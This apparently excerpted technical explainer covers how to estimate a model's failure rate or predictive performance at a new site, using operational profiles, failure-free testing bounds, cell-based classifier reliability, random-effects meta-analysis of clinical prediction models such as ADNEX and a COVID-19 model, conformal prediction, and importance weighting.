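John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, built software testing around the operational profile, the probability of each kind of input at a site, because users encounter some faults far more often than others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent about one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten over the same period.

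*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for the European Space Agency, describes Musa's experience with a telephone system in which 20% of the operations accounted for 90% of the use. Working out the operational profile, or how often each operation is used, took more effort than any other part of the method. Musa estimated that it takes about two person-months for a typical project with ten developers.

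A profile also has to record which inputs occur together. In one of the manual's examples, 45% of a hospital's patients are male and 10% are pregnant. If a tester drew sex and pregnancy independently, 4.5% of the test patients would be pregnant men.

The right profile to use depends on the decision. A supplier forecasting total failures across all its customers can test with an average profile. Littlewood and Strigini call the average profile useless for a dangerous plant that needs its own licence.

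### How many failure-free trials support a bound

Let p be the probability that a model fails on a case drawn at random from a site's profile. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a model with failure rate p would pass them all only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

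Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials with no failures, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. For a small failure rate p, the number of trials needed is roughly 3/p, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Allowing for one failure raises the number needed for the 1 in 1,000 claim to about 4,740. Proving an automated vehicle safe by road tests alone takes so many miles for the same reason.

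Independence matters because ten X-rays of one patient contain less information than X-rays of ten patients. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence greatly changed the conclusions.

The trials must also come from the site's own profile. Suppose a model fails on every X-ray that shows a pacemaker and on no others. At the vendor's hospital, 1 X-ray in 10,000 shows one, so the model has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials. The vendor can then claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which is true at that hospital. At a heart clinic where one X-ray in five shows a pacemaker, the same model fails on 20% of X-rays.

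### Two sites with different mixes

The alternative to testing afresh at the clinic is to keep the results for each kind of case separate. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of a site's cases and the model fails on a fraction rᵢ of them, the overall failure rate is

$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i .$$

Suppose a model reads images that staff can sort into three grades of sharpness.

| Kind of image | Failure rate | Share at site A | Share at site B | Contribution at A | Contribution at B |
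|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 90% | 60% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Slightly blurred | 1% | 9% | 30% | 0.09% | 0.30% |
| Badly blurred | 10% | 1% | 10% | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| All images | | 100% | 100% | 0.28% | 1.36% |

The model fails almost five times as often at site B, although its failure rate for each kind of image is the same at both sites. Site B reuses the three failure rates, which were measured on labelled images. It only has to measure its own mix, which it does by sorting a sample of its images, and this requires no labels. If 50 of 500 images are badly blurred, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 2.6 percentage points. If the share of badly blurred images is off by that much, and the share of clear images is off by the same amount in the opposite direction, the estimated overall failure rate is off by about 0.26 points.

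Littlewood and Strigini describe the same calculation for spacecraft software, which behaves differently during launch, orbit and landing. They say it gives the reliability in a new environment "without new tests" if the failure rate in each mode stays the same and the engineers know how much time the craft will spend in each. Engineers who don't know the time shares can still calculate a range for the reliability.

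Some of the failure rates may be estimated from only a few cases. Suppose site A tested 3,000 images in its usual mix. Only 30 were badly blurred, and the model failed on 3 of them, so the 95% confidence interval for that failure rate is 2% to 27%. If the other rates are held fixed, the overall rate is between 0.2% and 0.45% at site A but between 0.6% and 3.0% at site B. A developer who expects to sell to many sites should therefore test many more badly blurred images than any one site would supply. With 100 failures in 1,000 such images, the range for site B narrows to between 1.2% and 1.6%. Zhao notes that testers may oversample difficult cases as long as they reweight the results to match actual use.

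Reuse fails when the rates differ by site, which can happen in two ways. First, a category can cover a different mix of cases at each site. Suppose the model fails on 5% of badly blurred images that a radiologist can still read and on 30% of barely readable ones. If barely readable images make up a fifth of the badly blurred ones at site A and half at site B, the failure rate for the category is 10% at A and 17.5% at B. The true overall rate at site B is then 2.11%, not 1.36%. Splitting the category solves this but requires more testing.

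The other is concept shift, where the right answer for the same image changes. If site B's doctors use a stricter definition of the disease, the failure rate can change within every category, however narrow, and detecting this requires labels from site B.

### When the tests and the site do not match

For a safety system that has passed every test, the number of failures in each category is zero, but the categories with few tests still limit what anyone can claim. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out by how much. Suppose testers have run nᵢ tests of kind i without a failure. The failure rates still plausible at the 95% level are those under which such a record has a probability of at least 0.05. Since (1 − r)ⁿ is never more than e^(−rn), all of them satisfy

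$$\sum_i n_i r_i \le \ln 20 \approx 3.0 .$$

The worst case for a site is that all the failures fall in the category with the fewest tests relative to its share of the site's cases. This gives an upper bound on the site's failure rate:

$$R \le 3.0 \times \max_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}.$$

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, but only 6 tests are of the rarest kind. At a site with the same mix as the tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the rarest kind makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the bound from the formula rises to 5.1%. An exact calculation from the same test results gives 4.0%, about 40 times the bound for the original mix.

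Adding 300 tests of the rarest kind brings the bound at that site back to about 0.1%. At a site where a different kind is ten percentage points more common than in the original tests, the bound could still be up to 2.3 times as high. Adding 300 tests of each kind makes the campaign 50% longer, but it restores the original bound for any site where no kind's share exceeds its share in the original tests by more than ten percentage points. A developer can do this once for all sites in that range, and each site then only has to check that its own mix falls within it.

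### Dividing the inputs into small cells

In these examples, someone already knew which kinds of input mattered. It is much less clear how to group the inputs to a neural network that classifies images, because a tiny change to an image can change the output. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing the whole input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same true label. The paper demonstrated the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points on a square into two classes.

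1. They estimated how close together two points with different labels can be. The answer was about 0.004 of the square's side, so they divided the square into 250 × 250 cells.
2. They estimated each cell's share of the operational profile, wᵢ, with a method that places a small smooth bump on every recorded point and adds the bumps together. This step needs no labels.
3. They gave each cell the label of the recorded points inside it. In an empty cell, they took the majority vote of the model's own outputs. If a cell contained points with different labels, they assumed that the model always fails there.
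4. They fed the model random points from each cell and counted the wrong outputs, which gave the failure rate rᵢ.
5. They multiplied each cell's failure rate by its share and added up the products.

Both quantities are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over into the total. If E and V stand for the mean and variance of an estimate, then

$$V[R]=\sum_i \Big(E[r_i]^2V[w_i]+E[w_i]^2V[r_i]+V[r_i]V[w_i]\Big),$$

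and the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is E[R] + 1.96√V[R].

The variance formula is correct only if the estimates for all the cells are independent. The shares cannot be fully independent, because they add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the minimum distance between classes can be determined from the recorded data, that these data represent the operational profile, that each cell has a single true label, that the model does better than chance in every cell, and that inputs are spread evenly within a cell. They acknowledge that developers often break the profile assumption by collecting equal numbers of each class for training. A site can correct this with its own unlabelled data.

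| Data | Error on the test set | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.4% |

If the test points come from the operational profile, the error on the test set estimates the same failure rate, so the two columns should roughly agree. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower estimates for the three sets of points to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the output. The treatment of empty cells probably contributes too, because a model that is wrong throughout an empty cell is counted as right there when its own vote sets the cell's label. The gap is tenfold for the sparse data, which leave more cells empty, and much smaller for the dense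 data.

The published confidence bounds also look too tight. For the Siemens data, the bound is 0.4899%, hardly above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula gives this bound only if the figure listed as a variance is really a standard deviation. If the figure is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

High-dimensional inputs are a more basic obstacle. With 250 divisions per variable, two variables give 62,500 cells and three give nearly 16 million, while an MNIST image has 784 variables, one for each pixel. For the two image sets, Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, divided up that smaller space and tested only the most common cells. Testing the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 still took almost seven seconds per cell, or about 43 hours in total. Zhao and colleagues calculated no confidence bound for either image set. They suggest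 covering perhaps 99% of use and assuming the model always fails on the rest, but that assumption alone could add a full percentage point to the estimated failure rate.

### From a classifier to a whole system

A classifier's failure rate does not show whether the vehicle that depends on it is safe, because reading a red light as green is dangerous, while the opposite mistake mostly causes delay. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the cell method and made its result one part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment.

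Engineers begin with the tolerable risk for the whole system, such as a risk no greater than that of a human operator. They then list the hazards and draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident. They work backwards through the tree to find the highest failure rate the classifier may have, and compare it with the estimate from the cells. Dong and colleagues tried this on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. A new site can reuse the template for the argument, but it needs its own profile and may have different hazards.

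### Broader categories for language models

Nobody can divide all possible requests to a large language model, a program that generates text, into a fine grid, so recent methods return to broad categories such as types of task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which categories with few tests borrow information from related ones. The assessor enters prior beliefs as ranges instead of exact values, so the result is also a range. According to Zhao, the evaluation included two reading-comprehension tests on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. Expected accuracy would be 87% at a site where 90% of requests resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, and 59% at a site with the opposite mix.

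Cases within a broad category still vary a lot. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt changed the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Two offices with the same types of task could therefore see different failure rates because their staff lay out requests differently.

A site must also be able to sort its cases into the categories before it knows the answers. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested three language models that read official web pages about chemicals, list the hazard warnings and vote on the result. They sorted substances by whether the official record contained one warning or several. Assuming that 20% of requests concern substances with one warning, they estimated a failure rate for the voting system of 3.6% to 6.2%. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the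 range widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. But a site cannot sort its own requests this way, because the number of warnings is part of what the models must find. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sorting by something visible in the request, such as the size of the molecule.

### Reusing a clean record from an earlier environment

Sometimes the only evidence is a long failure-free record from another environment, with no breakdown by kind of case. An assessor can use *conservative Bayesian inference* to give this record partial weight. Ignoring the record would waste information, and counting it in full would mean assuming that the new environment is no harder.

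Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Salako and Muhammad explain that in the conservative version, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessors use whichever gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability at a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but testing is least likely to reveal it. The odds in favour of the claim start at 4 to 1, and each failure-free trial multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999. Confidence in the claim reaches 83% after 200 failure-free trials and 98% after 3,000.

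Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, add a record from an earlier environment. Their example is an automated car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. They assume 90% confidence that the car fails no more often in summer, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of the total then and 14% in winter. They hold the same 80% belief as above about each season. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report 84.4% confidence in the claim with no winter record and 89.9% with a record of 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

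Both confidence figures appear too high. Without a winter record, the calculation above gives 83%. With one, the following prior meets every condition they state:

| Probability before testing | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | always fails | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just above 1 in 1,000 | just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | never fails | just above 1 in 1,000 |

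Updating this prior on the two records gives 85% confidence, so the guaranteed figure cannot be as high as 89.9%. On this calculation, the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth at most about 160 summer ones, which is still close to the published exchange rate. On either figure, the old evidence counts for much less than new evidence.

A longer winter record can even reduce confidence. After 10,000 failure-free winter scenarios, confidence under the same prior is only 76%, because such a record favours the row in which the car never fails in winter but does in summer. An assessor who finds that combination absurd has to justify another condition that excludes it. More generally, Salako and Muhammad note that a prior is conservative only relative to the evidence, the statistical model and the claim.

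The method also depends on judging that the new site is probably no harder than the old one. Weather and traffic records can support this judgement for a car moving from winter to summer. A hospital whose patients are sicker than the vendor's can't make the same argument, so it would have to go back to failure rates by kind of case or run its own tests.

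## Using results from many sites to predict the next one

Failure rates by kind of case are useful only if someone knows which kinds matter. Often nobody knows why a model does well at one hospital and badly at another. If the model has run at enough hospitals, an assessor can still treat each hospital as one observation, measure how much the results vary, and use that variation to predict the result at an untested hospital.

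### Leaving out one site at a time

A developer with data from several sites can use all of it for both training and testing through *internal-external cross-validation*. The developer trains a model on every site but one, tests it on the remaining site, and repeats this until each site has been the test site once. The heart-valve study described earlier did this with five Dutch hospitals. If the model performs well at every site, the developer trains a final model on all the data. If it performs poorly at some, the developer can see what kind of site the model may need adjusting for.

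In *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) warn that each round needs enough training data. Otherwise, a poor result may mean only that the model was fitted to too few patients.

Internal-external cross-validation across ten sites gives ten results, each for a slightly different model trained on the other nine sites. The final model is trained on all ten, so none of them can provide an external test of it. The procedure therefore tests the method used to build the model. A hospital buying a finished model needs results for that model, with its parameters fixed, from sites that supplied none of the training data.

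### The average site and the next site

Both kinds of results can go into a *random-effects meta-analysis*, which separates real differences between sites from chance. Site i supplies an estimate, such as its c-statistic, with a standard error sᵢ that reflects how many patients it tested. The estimate has three parts:

$$\hat\theta_i=\mu+u_i+e_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2),\qquad e_i\sim N(0,s_i^2).$$

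Here μ is the average performance over sites, uᵢ is the site's true departure from that average, and eᵢ is sampling error. The standard deviation τ measures how much true performance differs between sites.

To estimate μ, the assessor gives each site a weight of 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). The τ² term limits the weight of large sites because, when sites differ, even a precise result from one hospital gives limited information about the others. For example, if τ is 0.04, a large site with a standard error of 0.01 gets about five times the weight of a small site with a standard error of 0.08. If τ were zero, it would get 64 times the weight.

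With k sites, the average has a 95% confidence interval of μ̂ ± t(k−1) × SE, where SE is the standard error of the average and t(k−1) is a multiplier from Student's t distribution, close to 2 when there are many sites. The usual *prediction interval* for the true performance at a new site is

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\times\sqrt{\tau^2+SE^2}.$$

Suppose ten sites give a mean c-statistic of 0.80, with τ = 0.04 and SE = 0.015. The multiplier for the prediction interval is 2.31 and √(τ² + SE²) is 0.043, so the c-statistic at the next site may lie between about 0.70 and 0.90. The mean is known to about ±0.03.

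Testing more sites shrinks SE but not τ. If the other sites resemble these ten, the two intervals change as follows:

| Sites tested | Average known to within | Next site within |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.12 | ±0.62 |
| 5 | ±0.06 | ±0.14 |
| 10 | ±0.03 | ±0.10 |
| 20 | ±0.02 | ±0.09 |
| 100 | ±0.01 | ±0.08 |

Epic's own tests of its sepsis model covered three sites. Results from three sites give almost no information about performance at a fourth, because three values are too few to estimate the spread between sites well. After about twenty sites, testing more hardly narrows the prediction interval, because the remaining width reflects real variation between sites. Only a better model or local adjustment can reduce that variation.

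Riley and colleagues' analysis of QRISK2, a model that predicts ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, clearly shows the difference between the intervals. Across 364 general practices in the UK, the average c-statistic was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88.

Studies often report a different statistic, I², which is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between sites rather than chance. A high I² does not necessarily mean that those differences are large. For QRISK2, I² was 81%, yet nearly all practices could expect a c-statistic above 0.76. I² rises when each site tests more patients, even if the differences between sites stay the same. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how large the differences are, which the prediction interval shows in the units of the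 performance measure.

The c-statistic cannot exceed 1, so a symmetric interval around a high average can include impossible values. Analysts therefore usually pool its *logit*, ln(c/(1 − c)), which has no upper or lower limit, and convert the result back. In the ten-site example, this moves the interval from 0.70–0.90 to about 0.68–0.88. For the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E), they pool the logarithm, so that half the expected number of events and twice the expected number count as equally large errors.

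### A COVID-19 model in 24 cohorts

de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, tested eight models on 46,914 hospital patients from 18 countries. One of them, developed in Wuhan by Wang and colleagues, predicts death in hospital from age, high blood pressure and heart disease. Its inputs were available in 24 cohorts, some of them single hospitals and others whole countries, with between 25 and 25,056 patients each.

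| Measure | Average (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval for a new site |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.77 (0.73 to 0.80) | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| O:E ratio | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.82) | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.56) | 0.34 to 0.66 |

The original publication reported a c-statistic of 0.88 in the development data and 0.83 in a validation set. Based on the intervals in the table, about one new site in seven would have a c-statistic below 0.70. The O:E ratio is far less predictable. The model might predict four times as many deaths as occur at one site and only about half as many as occur at another. Roughly one new site in four would have a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25.

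The average ratio of 0.65 may be low partly because of how the model was tested. Wang and colleagues had not published the model's intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk, so de Jong and colleagues had to approximate it from a chart. A wrong intercept would push the ratio in the same direction at every site, so it could explain little of the spread between sites.

The *calibration slope* is the factor by which the model's coefficients should be multiplied to fit the new data. A slope of 0.50 means that the predicted risks are much too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Because the whole prediction interval lies below 1, the next site would almost certainly have this problem too. The developer could correct most of it for all sites at once by roughly halving the coefficients. But no single correction to the overall level of risk would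 suit both a site with a ratio of 0.23 and one with a ratio of 1.89.

A good average can be more misleading than a poor one. A model by Xie and colleagues had an average O:E ratio of 0.96 over nine cohorts, close to the ideal of 1, but its prediction interval ran from 0.21 to 4.28.

A small local adjustment sometimes removes most of the variation between sites. Riley and colleagues describe a test of a breast cancer survival model in eight countries, where the prediction interval for the calibration slope was 0.41 to 1.58. When the researchers re-estimated the baseline death rate in each country and left the effects of the predictors unchanged, the interval narrowed to 0.93 to 1.08. In that case, every country could use the developers' predictor effects and had to estimate only the baseline death rate from its own data.

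A site can also narrow its prediction by using what it knows about its patients. In a study of coronary heart disease that Riley and colleagues cite, the c-statistic rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. Their own analysis of QRISK2 found lower c-statistics in practices with older patients and more smokers, so such a practice should expect a result below the average of 0.83. Riley and colleagues advise choosing these variables in advance, because an analyst who tries enough of them will find some that match the results by chance.

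### Ovarian tumours in 17 centres

Another group of models varied much less in performance. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer in patients managed surgically* (Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues, 2020) tested six ways of distinguishing malignant from benign ovarian tumours in 4,905 patients at 17 centres. The opening section's comparison of specialist cancer centres with other hospitals comes from this study.

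ADNEX, which estimates the probability of malignancy, had an average c-statistic of 0.94 when it included the blood marker CA125. An older score, the Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), averaged 0.89, with a prediction interval of 0.74 to 0.96. Calibration varied between centres for every model that gave a risk estimate, but it varied least for ADNEX with CA125.

RMI came from data on 143 patients at one hospital, while ADNEX came from data on 5,909 patients at 24 centres in ten countries and includes the type of centre as a predictor. Training on varied sites may explain why ADNEX transfers better to new sites, but ADNEX also uses more information about each tumour, and comparing the two tools cannot separate these explanations.

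### Whether any model is ever validated

A model that performs well in many places is a test for the argument of *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, which Van Calster and colleagues published in 2023. The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Patient populations differ from place to place.
2. Ways of measuring predictors and outcomes differ too.
3. Populations and measurements change over time.
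4. A model's performance will therefore differ between places and over time.
5. So no prediction model is ever truly validated.

The first premise is hard to dispute. In the ovarian study, average age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56, and patients differed even between Italian cancer centres. For the second premise, Van Calster and colleagues give the example of the Wells score for blood clots in the lung, which asks doctors whether another diagnosis is less likely than a clot. Agreement between doctors' answers was only halfway between chance and perfect. For the third, they cite models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, which increasingly overestimated risk between 2003 and 2012, much as EuroSCORE did for heart surgery.

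The premises support the first conclusion less strongly than they seem to, because they do not show *how much* performance will differ. A model's predictions can remain accurate at a new site with older patients if the model handles age correctly. The size of the variation has to be measured for each model, and it can differ widely between models, as the prediction intervals for the Wang model and ADNEX show.

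The second conclusion depends on what "validated" means. If it means guaranteed to work at the next site, no number of tests can validate a model, and the three premises are hardly needed. Van Calster and colleagues concede that consistent results from tens of varied locations would be "important and reassuring". In *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) object to the word "validated" because it suggests a yes-or-no answer, when the purpose of a test is to measure performance. In their view, the useful claim is one such as "a new site of this kind has a 95% chance of a c-statistic above 0.85".

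ADNEX comes close to the case that Van Calster and colleagues imagine. In *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2024) pooled results from 43 centres in 18 countries for the version of the model that includes CA125. The average c-statistic among patients who had surgery was 0.93, with a prediction interval of 0.85 to 0.98. They also estimated a 95% chance that using the model at a new centre would be better than both referring every patient to a cancer centre and referring none, if doctors accept up to nine unnecessary referrals for each cancer referred.

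A model can have a respectable average c-statistic and still be unlikely to be useful at a new centre. A follow-up study by Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2025), *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models to estimate the risk*, compared ADNEX and RMI on the same patients. ADNEX had a 96% chance of being useful at a new centre, while RMI had a 15% chance despite an average c-statistic of 0.85.

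The reason is that RMI, at its usual cut-off, misses too many cancers. Suppose 350 of 1,000 patients have a malignant tumour, and apply the average sensitivities and specificities from the comparison:

| Per 1,000 patients | Refer everyone | ADNEX | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 0 | 25 | 137 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 650 | 150 | 52 |

Compared with referring everyone, using RMI avoids 598 unnecessary referrals but misses 137 cancers. Each missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary referrals, so the misses count as about 1,230, and the hospital would do better to refer everyone. Using ADNEX avoids 500 unnecessary referrals and misses 25 cancers, which count as about 220.

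Barreñada and colleagues rated 91% of the ADNEX validations at high risk of bias, mostly because they were small, left out patients with missing data or did not check calibration. When they used only the better studies, the chance that ADNEX would be useful fell to 89%. Three of the reviewers, including Van Calster, belong to the group that developed ADNEX, although independent statisticians assessed the studies linked to that group.

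The concession therefore answers more of the original argument than Van Calster and colleagues allow. Tests at tens of varied centres can support a definite claim, with a stated probability, about discrimination at the next centre. The third premise, about change over time, is the one that even a very large set of test sites does not refute, because such tests cannot support a similar claim about next year. All the data for the COVID-19 study came from before May 2021, mostly before widespread vaccination, and another hundred hospitals from the same months would have added no information about vaccinated patients.

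### Conformal prediction for a new site

The prediction intervals above assume that true performance is normally distributed across sites, and a dozen results are too few to check this. A cruder guarantee requires only that the sites are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing any results, the assessor has no reason to expect the new site to rank higher or lower than any other. With k tested sites, the new one is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that its measured result is worse than every result so far is at most 1/(k + 1). This is 9% with ten tested sites and 5% with 19.

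*Conformal prediction* applies the same ranking argument to individual cases. The model returns a set of possible labels in place of a single one. For an ovarian tumour, the set might contain "borderline" and "early-stage cancer" but exclude "benign". The basic method has four steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly a label fits a case, such as one minus the model's probability for that label.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of n labelled cases.
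3. Take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as a threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 10%, this is the 90th.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new case is exchangeable with the labelled ones, the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. But patients at a new hospital are not exchangeable with patients from the old ones. Patients at the same hospital share its equipment, staff and habits, so data on ten thousand patients from five hospitals are a sample of only five hospitals.

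Versions for grouped data deal with this by drawing one patient at random from each site or by giving every site the same total weight. The guarantee then holds for a random patient at a new site, provided that site is exchangeable with the others. It covers only the average across sites, so a 90% guarantee can be met with coverage of 95% at ten sites and 40% at an eleventh.

Versions of conformal prediction for multiple environments give a guarantee about the site as a whole. The assessor finds the threshold that each of the k sites would have needed to cover 90% of its own patients, ranks these thresholds, and uses the ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest. With probability at least 1 − δ, this threshold will also cover 90% of a comparable sample of patients at a new exchangeable site. For δ = 10%, this requires at least nine sites. With nine or ten, the threshold used is the highest that any site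 needed, so most sites get larger prediction sets than they need.

The size of a prediction set matters because a set that lists every possible diagnosis always contains the correct one but is useless. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined when prediction sets can be both reliable and small. They required coverage for each class separately, so that good results for healthy patients cannot make up for poor results for sick ones.

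They proved that labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target data are not enough in general. For example, two hospitals could have patients with identical recorded inputs, but a certain group of patients has the disease only at the first hospital. A method that sees no labels from either hospital must return the same sets at both. To cover the sick patients at the first, it has to include "disease" for the whole group, which makes its sets needlessly large at the second.

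Labels from the target solve the problem at a price. For K classes and a confidence of 1 − δ that every class reaches its coverage, the procedure of Han and colleagues needs at least

$$m=\frac{\ln(\delta/2K)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

labelled cases of each class, rounded up. Otherwise it must put that class into every set. With two classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the minimum is 42, so a hospital with a prevalence of 2% would have to check about 2,100 patients to find enough sick ones. Accurate thresholds take more, and halving the error in a threshold requires about four times as many labels.

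In the experiments, thresholds from the source sometimes worked tolerably and sometimes failed. A model for recognising human actions in recordings kept 88% overall coverage on new people, but coverage for the weakest tenth of the actions was 74%. On a different dataset with other sensors, overall coverage fell to 50% and some actions were almost never covered. Setting a separate source threshold for each action helped in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

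The theorem is consistent with the guarantee for exchangeable sites, because exchangeability is itself an assumption that connects the old sites with the new one. A hospital without labels can rely on that assumption and accept large sets. Once it has enough labelled cases of each class, it can replace the threshold from other sites with one calculated from those cases.

### Choosing the test sites

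Prediction intervals and conformal guarantees both assume that the tested sites were drawn at random from the sites where the model will be used. But researchers test where they have colleagues, good records and permission. Hospitals chosen this way tend to resemble each other, which makes the measured τ too small. They may also take better measurements than other hospitals, which would make the average performance too high. Adding more hospitals of the same kind narrows the confidence interval without correcting these biases.

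The ovarian study shows how this can happen even in careful work. Van Calster and colleagues began with 36 centres and excluded 19 that had recruited fewer than 50 patients, had not enrolled patients consecutively or had poor follow-up for more than 30% of them. These exclusions made the labels more trustworthy, but hospitals with poor follow-up may also examine patients less carefully, and they can use the model too. Everyone who performed the scans was a trainer or had passed a certification test, so the results may not hold where staff have had no such training.

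One of ADNEX's main purposes is to help hospitals decide whom to refer to a cancer centre, yet 35 of the 47 studies that Barreñada and colleagues found took place only in cancer centres, and just two took place only in other hospitals. The 95% chance that ADNEX will be useful at a "new centre" therefore applies best to centres that already have the specialists.

Choosing sites at random does not help if the list of candidates is unrepresentative. Bouyamourn (2026) studied this problem for policy experiments in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*. An experiment can measure a policy's effect correctly at every chosen site and still mislead researchers about the places where the policy will apply, and they cannot detect this from the experiment's results alone. The same reasoning applies to trained models, with a site's error rate in place of the policy's effect.

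In one simulation, Bouyamourn used data from a class-size experiment in 75 Tennessee schools. The schools where the policy would apply were poorer than the candidate test schools. When they were one standard deviation poorer, choosing test schools at random gave an average error of 4.2 test-score points. Sorting the candidates into groups and choosing from each reduced the error to about 1.8, and a method that guards against a specified difference reduced it to 1.2. The last method had an advantage because Bouyamourn gave it the true direction of the difference. Developers of medical models often have some idea of the direction too, for example that most buyers will be smaller hospitals with older scanners.

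A developer can list the sites where the model is meant to run, with their size, type, equipment and disease rate, then sort them into groups and draw some at random from each group, including those that are hard to reach. For large datasets, Riley and colleagues recommend setting aside 20 or more sites that cover a wide range of settings. A deliberately varied sample contains more unusual sites than a random one, so it will usually overstate the spread in performance across typical sites, which is safer than understating it.

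Riley and colleagues also advise choosing the sites in advance, so that a developer can't drop those where the model did badly. Van Calster and colleagues similarly warn that when journals require one external validation for every new model, researchers can meet the requirement by reporting a single site with a favourable result.

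## Estimating performance at a new site without labels

A hospital that took no part in any earlier test can run the model on its own patients' records and scans from the first day, but the diagnoses needed to check the outputs may take months to arrive. Several methods estimate performance from these unlabelled inputs and labelled cases from the source site. Because the new site's labels are missing, each method has to assume something about how the two sites differ.

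### Weighting source cases to match the target

Under covariate shift, a source patient and a target patient with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome. We can therefore estimate performance at the target from labelled source cases by reweighting them to match the target's mix of inputs. *Importance weighting* gives each source case the weight q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the distributions of inputs at the source and the target. The earlier calculation with clear and blurred images applied the same method to three categories.

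Assessors seldom know p and q, but they can estimate the ratio with the membership classifier described earlier, which gives each case a probability π(x) of coming from the target. The earlier weights gave target patients the source's mix of inputs. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, use the reverse weights to give source cases the target's mix. They take labelled source cases that the developer did not use to build the model, multiply each case's loss by its weight, add up the products and divide by the number of target cases, n_Q. The estimated loss at the target is

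$$\hat R_Q=\frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{source}}\frac{\pi(x_i)}{1-\pi(x_i)}\;\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Some of this literature uses "transport" in a narrower sense. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* uses "transportability" when the new population is distinct from the old one, as when family doctors use a model built in Manchester's hospitals. It uses "generalisability" when the new population includes the old one, as when all UK hospitals use that model.

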